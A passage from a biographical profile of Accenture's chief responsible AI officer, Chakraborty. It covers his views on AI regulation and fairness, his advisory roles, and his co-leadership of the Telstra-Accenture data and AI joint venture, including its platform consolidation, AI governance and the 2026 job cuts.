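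Suppose a bank trains a supplier's model on ten years of its own loan decisions, and those decisions were unfair to some applicants. The supplier has never seen the records, so only the bank can test for the problem, and it needs its own safeguards. The supplier is still responsible for faults in the original model, which the bank may be unable to inspect.

Li advised companies to talk to policymakers early, try new systems in pilots and sandboxes (controlled settings for testing), and follow international standards if they operate in several countries. Chakraborty agreed that business should tell governments what works and what doesn't. This is reasonable because officials rarely see how companies use AI day to day. But companies also have a stake in which rules officials consider practical, and Accenture earns money from helping clients comply with those rules.

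He also raised the problem of fairness, which he said has 50 different definitions. That number is loose, but the definitions can conflict. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If it lends to exactly those people, it treats everyone who would repay alike, but it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To approve 50% of each, it would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who wouldn't. The bank can't satisfy both definitions, so someone has to choose between them. Li's answer was to judge each case separately, considering how a company collects and uses its data. In market research, for example, she said the data has to reflect the population a company is studying, even if that population is uneven.

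Li called the idea that AI takes jobs away a myth and said companies badly need generalists who can connect different fields. Chakraborty said he was "in the same camp". The later figures on young customer-service workers make their optimism look too simple.

### Advisory and charitable roles

Chakraborty sits on the advisory board of Gies College of Business at the University of Illinois, according to biographies from LEADERS Magazine, MWC Barcelona and the University of Notre Dame Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference* page. The three biographies share much of their wording, so they probably count as one source. None includes the date he joined or his duties.

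Chakraborty has been Accenture's national sponsor for Upwardly Global and a member of its board. The US nonprofit coaches and mentors skilled immigrants and refugees so that they can restart their professional careers. He was already the sponsor by 12 February 2024, when the Asian American Business Roundtable published his biography. Upwardly Global announced his board seat in an undated notice that gives the job title he held before May 2024, so he probably joined around the first half of that year. LEADERS Magazine still listed both roles in April 2025. MWC Barcelona's more recent biography, written after he moved to Melbourne, mentions only the sponsorship. He may have left the board, or the biography may be incomplete.

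His newest outside role is in telecoms. TM Forum, an alliance of more than 800 telecoms and technology organisations, announced in the first half of 2026 that he had joined its AI and Data Mission Board. The board helps network operators move AI from pilots into everyday use, with the same discipline they apply to any critical system. Its main project is the AI-Native Blueprint, a set of shared standards and methods. The first three pieces of work cover supplying AI models as a service, managing data products from creation to retirement, and securing the interactions of AI agents. An operator that lets agents change its network needs to know which agent gave an instruction and whether it had permission. Chakraborty's role is to support this work, which also suits Accenture because it sells AI services to the same operators.

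## The Telstra joint venture and his present duties

In late 2024 Chakraborty moved from Chicago to Melbourne to help run a new company that Accenture was forming with Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms operator. The two companies announced the plan on 15 January 2025, and the venture began work on 1 April. It has seven years to carry out Telstra's plans for data and AI. Accenture owns 60% of the venture and Telstra owns 40%, but Telstra keeps control of the strategy (Accenture, 2025).

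### Money, staff and the telecoms ban

The announcement gave no price. The commonly quoted figure of A$700 million comes from the press and seems to cover only Telstra's contribution. Wiggins (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review article *‘It’s like a marriage’* that Telstra was investing A$100 million a year for seven years. Accenture declined to say how much it was investing, though TelecomTV's *Telstra to form AI joint venture with Accenture* reports that both companies would contribute funding and staff.

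By May 2025 the venture had about 1,200 people, half from each company. Accenture's half included AI specialists from Australia, the US, India and Singapore, working in Telstra's Australian offices and Accenture's Indian ones. Telstra had told the Communication Workers Union that the venture would affect 726 data and AI roles, according to CWU's *Telstra has announced a joint venture with Accenture* (2025). That is about 120 more than the roughly 600 people who came from Telstra, and the difference may include vacancies, redundancies and people who turned down the offer.

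Chakraborty and Dayle Stevens, Telstra's data and AI executive, ran the venture as co-chief executives. Stevens told Wiggins that Telstra couldn't work out how to go fast enough alone. It had a five-year plan for data and AI and wanted to finish it in two years. It also planned to cut down from 18 data and AI providers to two joint ventures, this one and an older one with the Australian analytics firm Quantium. Having fewer providers makes the work easier to coordinate, but makes Accenture harder to replace if the work goes badly.

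Kim Krogh Andersen, then Telstra's head of product and technology, said Accenture was looking for "a reference customer" it could invest in. According to Wiggins, Accenture expected to use the experience to win other clients.

The venture's terms limit how it can do so. The Accenture staff who joined may not work for any other telecoms company during the seven years, and Chakraborty said their work for Telstra "stays within Telstra". He hoped to discuss some of it at trade shows with Telstra's agreement. The ban doesn't cover the rest of Accenture, which announced a joint venture with another telecoms company, Jio of India, in December 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Accenture and Jio joint venture to provide enterprise autonomy*). A different executive, Senthil Ramani, leads that venture. It's less clear how the ban applies to Chakraborty's other job, in which he meets senior executives from Accenture's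 clients.

### Data platforms and other results

Telstra wants AI to process invoices, write software, and predict faults on its fibre cables, a problem similar to the one in Accenture's 2018 network patent. AI would also summarise a caller's history so that customer service staff don't have to put the caller on hold to look it up. The venture is also meant to bring in AI agents.

Most of this depends on tidying up Telstra's data first. Over the years, its departments each bought their own data systems, leaving the company with about 80 platforms. If one platform lists a customer's broadband as active and another lists it as disconnected, an AI assistant that reads only the first will tell the customer that nothing is wrong.

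Telstra wants to get down to three platforms. The count has fallen as follows:

| Date | Data platforms |
|---|---|
| "A couple of years" before 2025 | nearly 80 |
| July 2025 | about 32 |
| October 2025 | 30 |
| December 2025 | 27 |
| August 2026 | 17 |
| Target, mid-2027 | 3 |

Stevens gave the starting figure of nearly 80 in iTnews' *Telstra eyes AI multi-agent systems for its processes*. The August 2026 figure comes from the full-year results that Telstra (2026) filed with the Australian stock exchange. Telstra closed 15 platforms in the year to June, so it must have had about 32 when that year began. The venture was then three months old and, by Andersen's account, still in transition, so about three-quarters of the closures so far came before it could have had much effect.

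The venture can more fairly be credited with a share of the 15 closures since. The target also looks within reach. Lichtenberg reported in December 2025 that Telstra planned to finish within 18 months, or by June 2027. Telstra closed ten platforms in the next eight months, and at that rate it would close the remaining 14 by about July 2027. The last few may take longer if Telstra has left the hardest until the end.

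Credit for the AI tools is also mixed, because Telstra had built one of them, AskTelstra, before the venture existed, according to Accenture's January 2025 announcement. University of Notre Dame's *AI Powered Enterprise Reinvention*, a summary of a talk Chakraborty and Stevens gave in October 2025, features AskTelstra, which answers staff questions from Telstra's internal information. It serves 8,000 frontline staff and saves about a minute on each customer call, or roughly 16,700 hours per million calls, which is a year's work for about ten full-time employees. The talk also covered a tool for store managers, who used to spend 90 minutes a day going through more than 40 dashboards and now need less than ten minutes.

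Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, reported further progress in August 2026. Average waits for customers who phone had fallen to two minutes, and the company's AI assistant was answering questions for more people. Telstra had also built a central system for tracking where it uses AI, at what cost and with what risks, and for switching applications from one AI model to another. Brady presented these as Telstra's results and didn't specify the venture's part in them.

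### AI guardrails at Telstra

Chakraborty told Wiggins that Accenture would help Telstra develop ethical standards and guardrails against malicious uses of AI. He saw an advantage in doing the development "within the four walls of Telstra" rather than at an outside supplier. By February 2026 the venture counted responsible AI governance among its achievements, according to iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions*.

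The *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026), from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, describes that governance best. An employee who wants to introduce an AI system enters it in a central register and answers plain-English yes-or-no questions about it. The answers determine whether the system is classed as high or low impact. A council with members from legal, cyber security, customer design and other teams meets weekly and must review every high-impact system. Telstra's AI risk team checks the low-impact entries once a month for misclassified systems. Staff also had to finish a responsible AI course before using Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and more than 18,000 did.

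This resembles the second of Chakraborty's five recommended steps, an inventory of AI systems with a risk rating for each. But Telstra had a risk council for data and AI before the venture began, and the current one is a redesign of it. The case study mentions neither the venture nor Chakraborty. He may have influenced the redesign, but the public evidence suggests it was mainly the work of Telstra's own staff.

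### The lessons he draws from Telstra

Chakraborty now uses Telstra as his main example when he advises other companies. He told the Notre Dame audience that only 8% of organisations succeed in making AI a core part of their business strategy. The university's summary doesn't cite the survey behind that number.

The Fortune interview shows the practical side of his view that an AI strategy is a business strategy. Most large companies fix their spending once a year, which Stevens thought too slow for AI, and Chakraborty presented the new company as a way around that. He also wanted the chief executive and their direct reports to back the work personally. A separate company is a slightly odd way to show that AI is part of the business, although he said the venture remained closely integrated with Telstra. Telstra is a fair example of the principle, but it didn't need a joint venture to adopt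 it, since the Human Technology Institute found that it has no standalone AI strategy and had already met its previous corporate plan's goal of improving all its key processes with AI by 2025.

He also warned companies not to get "carried away with the shiny AI" and neglect their data. This is his best-supported advice, since Stevens and Andersen both said Telstra had to fix its data before AI could give accurate answers. But Telstra didn't have to finish this work before AI became useful. AskTelstra was already helping staff while the company still had dozens of platforms to close.

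His claim about trust is harder to assess. He told the conference that companies struggle to get a return on AI "because of lack of trust". Lichtenberg took this partly as a remark about investors' faith in data-centre spending. But Chakraborty went on to talk about building trust into AI systems and winning over employees, so he probably meant that people won't use tools they don't trust. He made a similar point to TM Forum in 2026, saying AI would deliver real value only when companies trusted it to operate at scale.

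A tool might fail because people don't trust it, but also because it is inaccurate, expensive or not very useful. Telstra bought 28,000 Copilot licences before it could show a clear return, one of the "conviction-based bets" described in the Notre Dame summary. In June 2026, 86% of its licence holders used Copilot at least weekly. That suggests staff trust it enough to use it, but not that it earns back its cost. A company that doesn't calculate the return before buying a tool needs to do so afterwards, or it won't know whether low trust was the problem.

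### The 2026 job cuts

On 10 February 2026 the venture told staff it proposed to cut 209 positions, about 17% of its May 2025 workforce. Some of the work was no longer needed and some would move to the venture's team in India, but the venture didn't say how many jobs were in each group. A spokesperson told iTnews that Accenture's specialists in India would help deliver Telstra's plans faster and that costs would fall over time. There was a hint of this in the January 2025 announcement, where the venture was expected to become "more efficient and streamlined" as the work progressed.

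A source with knowledge of the cuts told iTnews that the venture had fallen short in introducing AI for customers and staff, and in making sure that new data platforms could do everything the old ones did. The spokesperson rejected this and cited strong progress, including the closure of old platforms. Telstra's later figures confirm that the closures continued, but don't show whether the new platforms were adequate replacements.

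The venture denied that AI was taking the jobs. Its spokesperson said in The Age's *Telstra to Cut 209 Jobs from AI Joint Venture* (2026), "We are not proposing that any roles be replaced by AI today." The union agreed with the venture on this, though on little else. CWU's *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026) states that the dispute "isn't about AI taking people's jobs" and describes the plan as replacing skilled Australians with cheaper workers overseas.

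This is plainly right for the jobs that moved to India, where people still do the work. It is less certain for the abolished jobs. Closing a data platform ends the work of maintaining it, with or without AI, but automation can also make work unnecessary, and the venture published no breakdown. The claim is also limited to "today", so it does not rule out later cuts. According to the Australian technology news site Information Age, Brady had told investors in May 2025 that Telstra would probably have a smaller workforce by 2030, partly because of AI.

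The union had three main objections. It thought Telstra had broken a promise, because the company had presented the venture as an investment in Australian jobs and skills. It feared that sensitive data, including data about government agencies, would be exposed abroad. And it expected Australia to lose the expertise permanently.

The first objection is partly fair. The venture had employed people in India from the start, and its founders had said they expected it to become more streamlined. But they had also said that its employees would be offered jobs at Telstra when the seven years ended, which did little to help those who lost their jobs after one year. The union's question about data was reasonable, but it had no evidence of a breach. Staff in India can work on records stored in Australia, so the risk depends on what they can see and copy, and the venture didn't explain its controls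 publicly. Paul Budde, an independent telecoms analyst, shared the concern about expertise. He asked in *Telstra Joint Venture Plans to Cut 209 Jobs as AI Projects Evolve* (Taylor, 2026) where the skills and control would sit "once the build phase is over".

On 2 March, the CWU set out some answers from the consultation in *Telstra's offshoring disgrace* (2026). The venture agreed to pay long service leave in proportion to time worked to anyone with at least 12 months' service. Employees who moved to Accenture roles would keep the venture as their legal employer and stay under Telstra's workplace agreement, but Accenture would direct their work. The union asked who the real employer would then be, and wanted firmer protection for people on parental leave and those whose visas depended on their jobs.

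The venture went ahead with almost all the cuts. Telstra later confirmed to Information Age that about 200 jobs had been cut after consultation. Those employees were still applying for other roles at Telstra and Accenture at the time, so the number who ended up out of work isn't known. The total excludes Telstra's separate cuts to its business-customer division, announced the same day, and a later proposal to cut about 160 roles at Telstra International under a different agreement with Accenture.

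Chakraborty advises companies to consider how AI affects their workforce. Strictly, this advice covers introducing AI systems, but moving jobs to India raises the same questions about who loses work, whether they can move to another role, and which skills the company needs to keep. The venture offered redeployment and career support, but there is no public sign that it assessed these effects before it proposed the cuts. Chakraborty was co-chief executive at the time. Unnamed spokespeople made the public statements, and no source describes his part in the decision or his opinion of it.

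### His posts in December 2026

Chakraborty appears to still hold both jobs, as Accenture's chief responsible AI officer and as co-chief executive of the venture. In May 2025, Wiggins described him as "most recently" the chief responsible AI officer before he was chosen for the venture, which could mean that he had left that post. But later sources list both titles: Notre Dame in October 2025, TM Forum in 2026, and MWC Barcelona in its speaker biography. No successor in either post had been announced by early December 2026.

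His partner, Stevens, moved in 2026 to a new Telstra-wide role covering long-term AI plans, trust and governance, according to iTnews' *Telstra elevates Dayle Stevens to company-wide AI role*. Joanna Knox took over as Telstra's data and AI executive and oversees both the Accenture and Quantium ventures, though iTnews doesn't give her the title of co-chief executive. The same article calls Chakraborty "US-based", while MWC Barcelona places him in Melbourne. Wiggins may explain the difference, as he remained a US employee of Accenture after the move.

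For Accenture, he oversees responsible AI strategy, work with clients' senior executives, technology partnerships and research. For the venture, he works with Telstra's leaders on its data and AI plans, including changes to how the business runs. Accenture also agreed in September 2026 to evaluate models made by the AI company Anthropic, but its Faculty business leads that work, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. No known source links Chakraborty to it.

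Holding both posts is in tension with his advice that responsible AI should be someone's whole job and not a "plus-one". One post rewards getting AI into use quickly, and the other requires him to slow it down when it isn't safe. Telstra has since separated the two functions. Stevens now reports to its chief general counsel, while Knox's data and AI team reports to the head of networks and technology. Chakraborty may have deputies who handle much of the oversight at Accenture, but the company hasn't said publicly how he divides his time.
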